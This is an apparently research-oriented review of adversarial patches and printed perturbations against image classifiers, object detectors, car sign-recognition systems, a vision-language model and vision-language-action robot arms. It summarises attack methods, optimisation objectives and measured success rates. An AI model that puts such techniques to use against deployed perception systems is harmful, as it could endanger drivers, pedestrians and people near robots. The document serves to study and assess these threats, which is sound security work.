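The choice of region matters in large networks too. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that give written answers to questions about pictures. Their program divides a picture into 49 tiles, blanks each one in turn and records how much the model's answer changes. It then attacks up to four tiles, starting with the one whose blanking changed the answer most. The score is the similarity between the model's answer and the text the attacker wanted, where 1 is a perfect match. Across four models and three tasks, unaltered pictures scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Attacks on tiles in random order scored 0.67 to 0.74, and attacks on the most sensitive tiles scored 0.80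 to 0.88.

Changing only the most sensitive tile, about 2% of the picture, gave scores of 0.63 to 0.68. Ai and colleagues also tested covering tiles without adding an adversarial pattern, a control that many sticker studies lack. The answers hardly changed, so the pattern caused most of the effect.

### Faint changes on paper

Kurakin and colleagues ran the main early test of whether perturbations of the whole image still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They contrasted their attack, which could change every pixel but only slightly, with the eyeglass frames, which could change only a few pixels but by a large amount.

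The attack had three versions. The one-step version raises or lowers every pixel value by the full limit, depending on the sign of its gradient. The other two change each value by one level at a time, for up to 20 steps when the limit is 16, and clip the result so that the total change stays within the limit. One of these is meant to produce any wrong label, and the other is meant to produce the label that the classifier rates least likely.

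Accuracy is more informative than the earlier destruction rates because the camera also causes errors on unaltered prints. The table shows the share of randomly chosen pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly for the smallest and largest limits tested. The software usually discarded 3% to 6% of the 102 pictures in each row because it couldn't find the corner codes.

| Attack | Limit per value | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed |
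|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| One step | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The one-step attack with a limit of 16 lowered accuracy as much on paper as in the file. The strongest attack in the files left only 1% of pictures correctly labelled there, but it lowered accuracy by just 11 percentage points once the pictures were printed. With a limit of 2 levels, the size of change in the linear example, it lowered accuracy by 3 points, or about three pictures. Each row uses a different random set of pictures, so small differences between rows mean little.

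To find out what destroys the patterns, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler changes to 1,000 image files. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks meant to produce any wrong label and fewer than 20% of those meant to produce the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the many-step attacks. Dimmer lighting therefore seems less likely to undo a faint pattern than a slightly out-of-focus camera is.

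They also showed several prints to a phone app that used a different model, and some of the altered prints changed the app's label. They demonstrated this on video but didn't measure how often it worked.

We can learn little from these experiments about altering a real object. Each sheet held an entire picture, so Kurakin and colleagues controlled the background as well as the object. To shift a real bottle's colours by a few levels, an attacker would have to reprint its surface. The turtle made by Athalye and colleagues shows that an attack can work without control of the background, but it needed much stronger colours over the whole shell.

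### Putting the printer in the loop

Kurakin and colleagues didn't prepare their patterns for printing, so we can't tell from their results whether faint changes are too weak to survive or the attack was badly suited to paper. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using a program that accounts for the real printer and camera.

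At each step, the researchers printed the current pattern, photographed it and classified the photograph. The program computed the gradient from that photograph and applied it to the digital pattern as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This shortcut works because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph too.

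They used six pictures, and ResNet-50 labelled five of them correctly when unaltered. The table shows how many it labelled correctly in the photographs after a 12-step attack in which any wrong label counted as a success.

| Limit per value | Ordinary attack | Attack with printer and camera in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

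Six pictures is a small sample, but the number of correct labels fell from five to zero at all three limits, which is hard to attribute to luck. Printing evidently doesn't erase every faint change. However, Xu and colleagues photographed each printout only once, so nobody knows whether the patterns would have survived a second photograph from a slightly different angle. They also needed the target's camera, or a similar one, for every step. And because they printed the whole picture, their result overcomes the printing obstacle but not the need to change the background.

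### Both attacks on the same models

Ai and colleagues also compared their patches with noise added to the whole image. In both attacks, the attacker sees only the model's answers. With the noise limited to 16 levels, the patches succeeded 81% of the time with 150 queries, compared with 69% for the full-image noise with 300 queries. Raising the noise limit to 64 levels closed most of the gap but made the noise obvious.

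This result shows that patches are easier to search for, not that they are the stronger attack. An attacker without gradients has to find a good direction by trial and error, which is easier with a few tiles than with a whole picture. If both attacks really had the same limit per value, the full-image attack could make every change the patch attack could, so the best full-image perturbation must be at least as effective as the best patch. Attackers with gradients succeeded 91% to 93% of the time with full-image perturbations, but the comparison includes no patch attack with the same access.

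The result needs caution even as a result about searching. The program uses 49 queries to rank the tiles, then tries 200 random variations at each step, so one step would take about 249 queries, more than the 150 reported for the entire attack. Ai and colleagues also describe replacing each tile with random noise, which would normally exceed a limit of 16 levels, and they don't say which model or pictures the success rates come from.

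Comparing types of network gives better evidence of whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites several studies in which vision transformers withstood full-image perturbations better than convolutional networks did. Gu and colleagues found the opposite with their tile attacks, which fooled transformers more easily. *Patch-Fool* disputes the first finding, arguing that transformers looked more robust only because researchers had tested them with attacks that weren't designed for them. On either view, a full-image test is a poor way to predict which network a sticker will fool.

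### Training against faint changes

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist full-image perturbations. In each round, a program alters the training pictures to fool the network, and the network learns to label the altered pictures correctly. The training normally allows only small changes to each pixel, so it's unclear whether it also helps against a sticker.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, who include three of the iCub study's researchers, tested this in *ImageNet-Patch* (2022). They made ten patches, including one for the label "cup", each covering about 5% of the picture. They computed the patches on three older networks, then pasted each patch into 5,000 pictures at random angles and positions. The table shows results for six networks that were not used to make the patches.

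| Network | Training | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, with patch | Target label reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, version 1 | Adversarial | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, version 3 | Adversarial | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

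The patches lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by 13 to 16 percentage points and that of the ordinary ones by 20 to 28. They almost never made an adversarially trained network output the target label. So the protection from adversarial training seems to extend a little to patches, especially in targeted attacks. But the training also made the networks less accurate on images without patches, and MobileNet, which had no such training, was the most accurate of the six on patched images.

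The test probably overstates the robustness of the adversarially trained networks. All the patches were made using networks with ordinary training, and they may transfer less well to a network trained differently. SqueezeNet, one of the networks used to make the patches, assigned the target label in 61.0% of cases, so knowing the network makes a large difference. Pintor and colleagues call their test approximate for this reason and recommend attacking each network directly for an accurate result. The two groups of networks also differ in design, and the detailed results include no ResNet-50 with ordinary training for comparison.

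The linear example shows why protection against one attack may not extend to the other. A full-image attack with a fixed limit per value moves the score in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. A sticker moves it in proportion to the same sum over only the weights it covers. Suppose training halves the total from 49,152 to 24,576, but a tenth of the new total lies under the sticker. The full-image attack now moves the score half as far, while the sticker moves it 2.5 times as far as before. Training against faint changes doesn't by itself prevent this, because it penalizes the total weight regardless of where the weight is.

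Training against several kinds of full-image perturbation at once may help more. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) tested networks trained this way on CIFAR-10's very small images, using patches and frames around the image that were not part of the training. It concludes that the robustness carried over "to some extent". *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) trained directly on patches that a program had moved to the most damaging positions, and this significantly improved robustness to patches. Someone worried about stickers therefore has more reason to train on patches than to rely on protection against faint noise.

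### Which attack is more practical?

*Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) calls full-image attacks unrealistic in the physical world, because the attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's view. This is right for a robot looking at a bottle. To use a sticker, the attacker needs access only to the bottle and can apply the sticker long before the robot sees it.

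The argument for stickers is weaker when the attacker supplies an image file, for example to a website that labels uploaded photographs, because a full-image perturbation then doesn't have to be printed and is harder to notice than a sticker. An attacker who has broken into a robot's software could also alter each frame, but could probably change the label directly. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes another attack, in which the sticker goes on the camera. This requires physical access to the robot rather than the bottle.

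A common reply is that people can see a sticker and remove it. Software can sometimes detect it too. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) measured how often patches fooled a classifier under different limits on how much each pixel could change, and how well several detectors caught them. The table gives the share of clean images that each of two detectors wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the attacks.

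| Limit per value | Attack succeeded | False alarms, new detector | False alarms, older baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.9% | 25.75% | 29.72% |
| 16 | 25.6% | 6.67% | 43.60% |
| 64 | 62.8% | 0.03% | 81.52% |
| None | 82.2% | 0.00% | 93.40% |

Stronger patches fooled the classifier more often but were easier for the new detector to catch, which supports the reply. The older detector, however, did worse as patches got stronger, so a conspicuous pattern isn't always easy for software to find. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector, and one who did might have found a pattern that avoided it.

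Patches needn't be conspicuous either. *IAP* (2025) reports a 99.2% success rate for a round patch that covered 11% of the picture and stayed close to the original by a standard measure of visual similarity, though the tests used image files. Xu and colleagues tried something similar in a driving simulator, altering a picture displayed on a rectangular screen in 20 street scenes. With the unaltered picture, a detector of cars and pedestrians had an average precision of 43.3%. This fell to 33.2% with changes of up to 2 levels, 17.1% with up to 4, and 4.2% with up to 8.

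In the same scenes, a patch with no limit on its colours lowered the precision only to 38.7% when the program ignored how the simulator would render it, but to zero when the program took the rendering into account. Accounting for the rendering mattered more than using strong colours. Xu and colleagues call their faint patches imperceptible based on the size of the changes and the look of the pictures, not a test with viewers. They left the problem of making the patches work despite changes in the surroundings to later research.

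On a bottle, this would mean replacing the label with a nearly identical reprint, which nobody would think to peel off. The simulated iCub sticker was much easier to see. But even an obvious sticker reveals the attack only if somebody looks at the bottle before the robot does and realises that the pattern is there to fool the robot. Product labels are already full of bright shapes, and the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues looked like graffiti.

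## What a misread object does to a deployed recognition system

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave a picture to a classifier and recorded the label. A robot or a car also has to find the object in the scene, and it may then combine several frames, remember an earlier reading or check another sensor before it acts. Any of these steps can stop a wrong label or make its effects worse. Researchers have measured this best for road signs, which many cars on sale already read.

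### Can a sticker fool a detector?

A detector searches the whole picture, draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had fooled classifiers that were given only hand-cropped images of the sign. The same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as the clean ones.

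Lu and colleagues blame the cropping. A neat crop puts the sign in the same place and at the same size every time, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact and shift from frame to frame, so the pattern's position in the box keeps changing. The sign classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to change fewer pixels.

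But the stickers had been computed against sign classifiers, so this tested whether they would transfer to detectors, not whether detectors would resist a pattern made for them. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, but that detectors weren't necessarily immune.

Three of the four researchers soon fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs to compute patterns that would fool Faster R-CNN. The patterns worked reliably when pasted into other videos, and they also fooled YOLO. The team then printed three of them at full size, stuck them over a real stop sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, worked better, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast between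 the sign and a tree behind it had helped.

The group that made the original stickers replied the same month. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reported new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was about 3 to 4 feet (roughly a metre) away. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) later gave the figures. The stickers target YOLO v2, which divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. Because one confident box is enough to detect the sign, the program that designs the stickers lowers the highest stop-sign probability in any box. It also moves, tilts and resizes the sign in simulated scenes, much more than the earlier method for classifiers did.

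| Pattern | Detector | Sign missed, indoors | Sign missed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% of frames | 63.5% |
| Full-size poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These attacks hide the sign. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) instead changed its label by attacking every box that Faster R-CNN proposed around it. Indoors, the detector labelled the stop sign a person 87% of the time. The attack recoloured all the red on the sign and left only the white lettering unchanged, so the result was closer to a new sign than to a sticker.

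By the end of 2018, research had shown that a printed pattern can fool a detector, but that the attacker has to design it for detectors and that the pattern usually has to be large or strong.

Detectors are also vulnerable to an attack that wouldn't work on a classifier given well-cropped images. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made a patch that causes a detector to miss other objects in the picture without touching them. In image files, it cut YOLOv3's average precision from 40.9% to 7.2% at the confidence threshold normally used for live video. They also printed it on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it had less effect on objects farther away and failed to hide some that were detected with very high confidence. The iCub's cropping would probably protect it from this attack.

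### Combining frames

All these results are shares of frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which tested patterns that hide objects and patterns that make nonexistent ones appear, also defines success as the share of video frames in which the detector is fooled. But a car only needs to detect a stop sign in enough frames, and early enough, to brake in time.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how attacks on a detector affect the rest of the driving system. They printed stop signs carrying patterns from three earlier attacks, put them at the roadside and filmed them as an approaching car would see them, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured from the videos how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then put those rates into a driving simulator, in which a tracker followed objects from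 frame to frame and other software planned the route and controlled the car. They ran each case ten times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

| Detector | Attack | Sign missed, average over distances | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
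| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks mostly failed at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had picked it up before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% also greatly overstates the attack's effect, because most of it comes from the detector's own weakness. YOLO v2 couldn't find even a clean stop sign more than 20 metres away. Averaged over distances in the same way, it missed the clean sign about 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

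However, the simulation favours the car because it dropped detections at random, at the measured rate for each distance. On a real road, failures probably come in runs, since consecutive frames show the sign from nearly the same place in the same light. A tracker copes well with scattered missed detections but less well with a long run of them.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how large a sign looks as a car approaches and how much distance the car needs to brake. The rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. So tracking protected the simulated car much less against patterns designed with tracking in mind than against those that weren't.

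### Tests on cars people can buy

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a production car's sign reader mistake one speed limit for another, without access to its software. They computed about 1,500 altered signs using their own classifiers, showed them on a television screen to a camera linked to a different classifier, and kept the roughly 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of viewing positions. They then selected some of these by hand to print and put up around a test track in the Negev desert.

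About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. This was good evidence that patterns can transfer to a commercial system that outsiders cannot inspect. But the 40% applies only to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, and the patterns covered the whole face of the sign.

The car's sign reader sometimes froze for about a minute. The researchers counted this as a success, so the car may have read fewer than 40% of the signs as the wrong speed limit. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored a sign, though a study of hiding attacks would have counted that as a success.

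The broadest test came six years later, when a team led by Ningfei Wang, who had also led the simulation study, tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models (UC Irvine, 2025). The team presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference. The attacks were meant to hide signs rather than make a car read one sign as another. Of 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

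The average of 6.67%, exactly two in 30, describes none of the cars well. One recognition function failed every time, while nearly everything else was unaffected. The result looks more like a complete failure in one place than a small risk shared by all cars, so the other 28 combinations offer little reassurance to someone who owns the vulnerable model.

The researchers say one likely reason for the low rate is that commercial systems remember signs. Another possible reason is that the attackers didn't know the models the cars used, and patterns often transfer poorly to other models, as the original stop-sign stickers did on detectors.

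### Remembering a sign

Some cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have driven past it, even if the system misses it in later frames. This is sensible, since a lorry might block the view for a second, but it also makes hiding a sign much harder than making one appear.

Suppose a car reads a sign ten times as it approaches, and a pattern has a 90% chance of fooling each reading, independently. To hide the sign, the pattern has to work all ten times, because one correct reading puts the sign in memory. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To make a false sign appear, the pattern has to work only once. The chance that it fails all ten times is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

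| Success on each reading | Sign stays hidden through ten readings | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

A pattern that fools only one reading in ten is useless for hiding a sign, but it would make the system report a false sign about two times in three. To hide a sign nine times in ten, a pattern has to fool about 99% of readings.

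Real readings aren't independent. When a sign worked for Morgulis and colleagues, it worked on nearly every lap, which suggests that success depends more on the particular sign and camera than on luck in each frame. If all ten readings always succeeded or failed together, a pattern that works on 90% of readings would hide a real sign 90% of the time and make a false one appear just as often. Most cars should fall between this case and full independence, so hiding a sign should be harder than making one appear.

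A sticker that relabels a sign has to produce the wrong reading and also prevent the right one from replacing it. If a car keeps its first confident reading, the sticker has to work from far away, where it covers few pixels. If the latest reading replaces earlier ones, it has to work up close. If the car takes a majority vote over ten independent readings, a sticker that produces the same wrong label 90% of the time decides the result about 99.8% of the time, while one that does so 40% of the time decides it about 17% of the time.

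*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the easier attack, which makes a system detect a road sign that isn't there. The team used an image generator to make pictures that look like adverts or street art but that the system classifies as road signs. An attacker can put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The team drove two commercial vehicles past each arrangement ten times, clearing the car's memory between runs, and the dashboard showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

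Memory accounts for part of a misread object's effect on a deployed recognition system. In tests that Ma and colleagues filmed at night, a false stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8% of frames, but they calculate that a system with memory would have registered the sign every time.

The gap between 97% and 6.67% is too large for memory alone to explain. The pictures were newer than the hiding attacks, their designers had worked specifically on transfer, and the vehicles may have been different. The pictures also weren't perfectly disguised. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took them for real signs, and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

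### From a reading to an action

Some sign-recognition systems only inform the driver. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a test in which a drone projected a false speed limit onto a building, and a Renault's camera system alerted the driver to a rise in the limit from 30 to 90 km/h. The car did not react, because the system cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator, and the driver could look at the street and ignore the alert.

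In other cars, a misread sign can change the car's speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported on a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85 mph. Drivers of these cars could tap a lever twice to set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed.

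The camera misread the sign, the car accepted a limit 50 mph too high, and the cruise control acted on it. The only remaining check was the driver, who had to request the new speed and could brake. Comparing the reading with a map of local speed limits, or rejecting large jumps in the limit, might have stopped the error earlier.

The McAfee team had started with four computed stickers, placed where they would fool the team's own webcam classifier. They removed the stickers one by one and found that a single piece of black tape about two inches long was enough to fool the car's camera. So the commercial camera was easier to fool than the laboratory classifier, and fooling it didn't require an optimised pattern. The result is less relevant to adversarial stickers than the headlines suggested, but more worrying for ordinary use, since dirt or damage could have a similar effect. A 2020 vehicle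 with a newer version of the camera didn't make the mistake, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

A misreading also has to happen early enough to change what the car does. Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign and those from two earlier methods in a driving simulator. The car stopped for theirs in all ten runs and never stopped for the older ones. In filmed tests on one detector, one of the older patterns worked only within about 15 metres, while theirs worked from as far as 30. The older patterns fooled detectors at close range, but too late to make the simulated car stop. This qualifies the arithmetic above, where one successful reading was enough wherever it happened.

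### Other sensors

A second sensor helps if the same pattern doesn't also fool it. Two cameras side by side can estimate distance by comparing how far an object shifts between their pictures, but stripes and other repeated patterns disrupt the comparison because the software can match one stripe with its neighbour. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers there found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking.

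These patterns change the estimated distance, not the assigned label, so they're a different attack from a sticker that gets detergent classified as a cup. They show that two cameras don't provide two independent checks. Depth also can't resolve most labelling errors. It can distinguish a flat poster from a solid object, but it helps little with a stop sign and a speed limit sign, which are both flat plates on poles.

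### What carries over to household and warehouse robots

A robot that sorts objects goes through much the same stages, but the percentages from road tests don't apply to it. The following account is an inference from how the stages work. It covers only robots with a separate recognition step, because some newer robots turn camera images directly into movements.

A sticker that makes a warehouse robot mislabel an item can do more harm than one that hides the item. If the robot's detector misses an item in a bin, the item probably stays there until somebody notices. If the robot mistakes detergent for a drink, it may pack the bottle with food. For a car approaching a stop sign, however, missing the sign is the dangerous error.

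Unlike a car, which passes a sign once and at speed, a robot can stop, pick up the bottle, turn it round and look at the back, where there may be no sticker. Taking more frames of the same side would help much less because, like the sign readings, they wouldn't be independent. The robot also needs something to trigger a second look, and a confident error won't trigger one.

A stored misreading could do more harm in a kitchen than on a road. The car discards a sign's label after passing it, but a household robot that wrongly records "cup, second shelf" might rely on that entry for days, long after the sticker has turned to face the wall or fallen off. Classifying the object again whenever the robot reaches for it would limit the damage.

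Robots can also use sensors that a printed pattern doesn't affect. A full bottle of detergent is much heavier than a cup, and the gripper can measure its weight as soon as it lifts the bottle. This helps only when the object differs in weight from what the classifier mistook it for, and the measurement comes too late if the robot has already chosen a grip that drops the bottle. A warehouse can scan a barcode, although an attacker could cover or replace that too.

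A sticker attack on the iCub is fairly harmless during teaching because the human teacher would correct a wrong label, but a robot working alone in a warehouse has no one to correct its mistakes.

### Use outside research

All the attacks on vehicles described here were tests by researchers. In its account of the Tesla test, McAfee says somebody could cause harm this way, but calls the work "highly academic at this time". This is one company's judgement rather than a count of incidents, and it covers nothing after 2020.

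Cost is unlikely to stop people from making adversarial stickers. Wang told UC Irvine that free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer would be enough. Getting the stickers to work is harder, as the 28 combinations with no effect show. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can instead take it down, which also affects human drivers.

A real attack might also go unrecognised. Many people who saw the taped speed limit sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, and the repeated patterns that confuse depth cameras occur naturally on fences. A driver whose car brakes for no apparent reason would probably blame the car. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried.

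## Patches against robots that turn camera images into actions

The iCub names an object before any other software acts on it. Many newer robot arms instead run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs movements. The network never has to name the bottle, so an attacker has no label to change, but a patch can still make the arm miss the bottle, stop moving or pick up something else.

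Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe the steps inside OpenVLA, an openly available model attacked in several of these studies. A vision encoder turns the image into features for each small tile. A second network converts those features into a form a language model can use, and the language model combines them with the words of the instruction. The last stage turns the result into seven numbers, which set how far the hand moves and turns and whether the gripper closes. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

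This cycle can help or hinder an attacker. An early error may put the arm in a position that never came up in training, where another error is more likely. But each new picture shows the result of the last movement, so the model can correct small errors before the task ends.

Researchers usually measure these attacks by counting how many tasks the robot completes. These counts are harder to interpret than a classifier's wrong labels, because robot arms often fail without an attack, and a large printed square might disrupt a model whatever is printed on it.

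### What the attacker optimises

The program that makes the patch still uses gradients to adjust the pixels inside a mask, usually with expectation over transformation, but it no longer optimizes class scores.

An attacker can aim for a particular movement. OpenVLA picks each of its seven numbers from a fixed list of values, so the attacker can treat one value as the target label and attack the model much like a classifier. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this with movements such as staying still. They gave errors in the hand's position a weight of 1, errors in its rotation 0.5 and errors in the gripper 0.2. They also used an image generator to make the patches look like ordinary pictures.

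Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, didn't choose a movement at all. Their program takes the model's features just before the last stage, with and without the patch, and makes the two sets as different as possible. Any large change counts, so they could train one patch on ten tasks that need different movements. If *h* is the list of features without the patch and *h*ₚ the list with it, their two measures of difference are

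relative distance = (length of *h*ₚ − *h*) ÷ (length of *h*)

cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between *h*ₚ and *h*)

Suppose the feature vector *h* is (3, 4). A patch that changes it to (6, 8) gives a relative distance of 1 but a cosine distance of 0, because the vector still points in the same direction. A patch that changes it to (4, −3) gives a relative distance of 1.41 and a cosine distance of 1. Liu and colleagues made one patch with each measure, and neither patch was better on every model.

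The closest equivalent of a targeted attack makes the robot complete a different task from the one it was given. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make an arm pick up a watch when told to pick up a toy bee. They gave the model the watch instruction, recorded its output, and adjusted the patch until the bee instruction produced the same output.

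A half-finished patch can move the arm to places it wouldn't reach in either task, where the recorded outputs are no longer the right ones to copy. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the robot again after each round of changes and recorded new outputs at the positions it reached. In simulation, this raised the average success rate of patches on five models from 46.6% to 53.5%, though it slightly weakened the attack on one. It helped full-image perturbations much more, raising their success rate from 46.9% to 85.2% on a different set of tasks.

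### Printed tests

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that aims to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and push the arm into sharply curving movements. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it on a stand in the workspace, facing a fixed overhead camera. An arm controlled by OpenVLA then attempted two tasks, 50 times each per condition.

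| Task | Completed, no patch | Completed, printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 36 of 50 (72%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Move the toy tiger from the red bowl to the gray bowl | 29 of 50 (58%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues report no trials with an ordinary printed square on the stand, so the table alone can't show how much of each drop the pattern caused.

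The attack needs less information than most because it uses only the first 10 to 40 frames of the robot's attempt, but it still needs access to the model's attention. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and printing takes longer, so a real attacker would probably watch one attempt and disrupt a later one.

Ye and colleagues tested their watch-and-bee attack on a real robot arm, with 15 trials per condition. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to, and the watch in 14 of 15. With their printed patch on the wall, the arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials when told to pick up the bee. A patch made with the older method, in the same spot, caused the same error in 4 of 15. If both methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't establish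 that the newer method works better when printed.

It is still good evidence that a printed patch can redirect an arm. A square that only distracted the robot might well make the arm drop a toy bee, but it would rarely make the arm pick up a watch instead. In simulation, patches of random noise redirected the robot in at most 1.6% of runs in any test.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to an arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This makes it fairly clear that the patch caused the stopping, but they don't say how many trials they ran, so we don't know how reliably the patch works.

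### Optimisation or obstruction?

The best evidence on how much the pattern itself matters comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues laid a patch 25 centimetres square on the table, beneath an object that the robot had to move. As a control, they put a random pattern of the same size in the same place. They computed their patches on the model FastWAM and used them unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Each figure in the table is the share of 400 trials in which the robot completed its task.

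| Model | No patch | Random patch | Best optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

On FastWAM, the optimised patch lowered success by 63 points, but a random patch lowered it by about 33, so more than half of the drop could have come from putting any busy pattern under the object. On LaWAM, the optimised patch lowered success by about 62 points and the random patch by only 7. Without the random patch as a control, the attack would look equally effective on both models.

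FastWAM's results also varied widely between groups of tasks, which its average doesn't show. In the group that tests understanding of spatial descriptions, FastWAM completed 55 of 100 trials with the random patch and 49 and 58 with the two optimised ones, so optimisation added little or nothing. In a group that varies the objects, it completed 69 with the random patch and only 8 and 10 with the optimised ones.

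The patch's position also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patches to fixed spots on the table, away from the objects, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of tasks. It completed fewer with a random patch beneath the object.

An attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles by changing where the patch goes. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put a patch beneath the second object. The five models completed 7 of 300 trials, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The researchers didn't run this test with a random patch.

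Other studies found smaller effects from unoptimised patches. Lu and colleagues report that OpenVLA completed 76.5% of simulated tasks with no patch, 71.7% with random noise and 0.5% with their optimised patch. In Han and colleagues' tests of the same model, an ordinary picture raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. Optimised versions raised it to 86% when the attacker saw only the model's outputs, and to 100% when the attacker had full access to the model.

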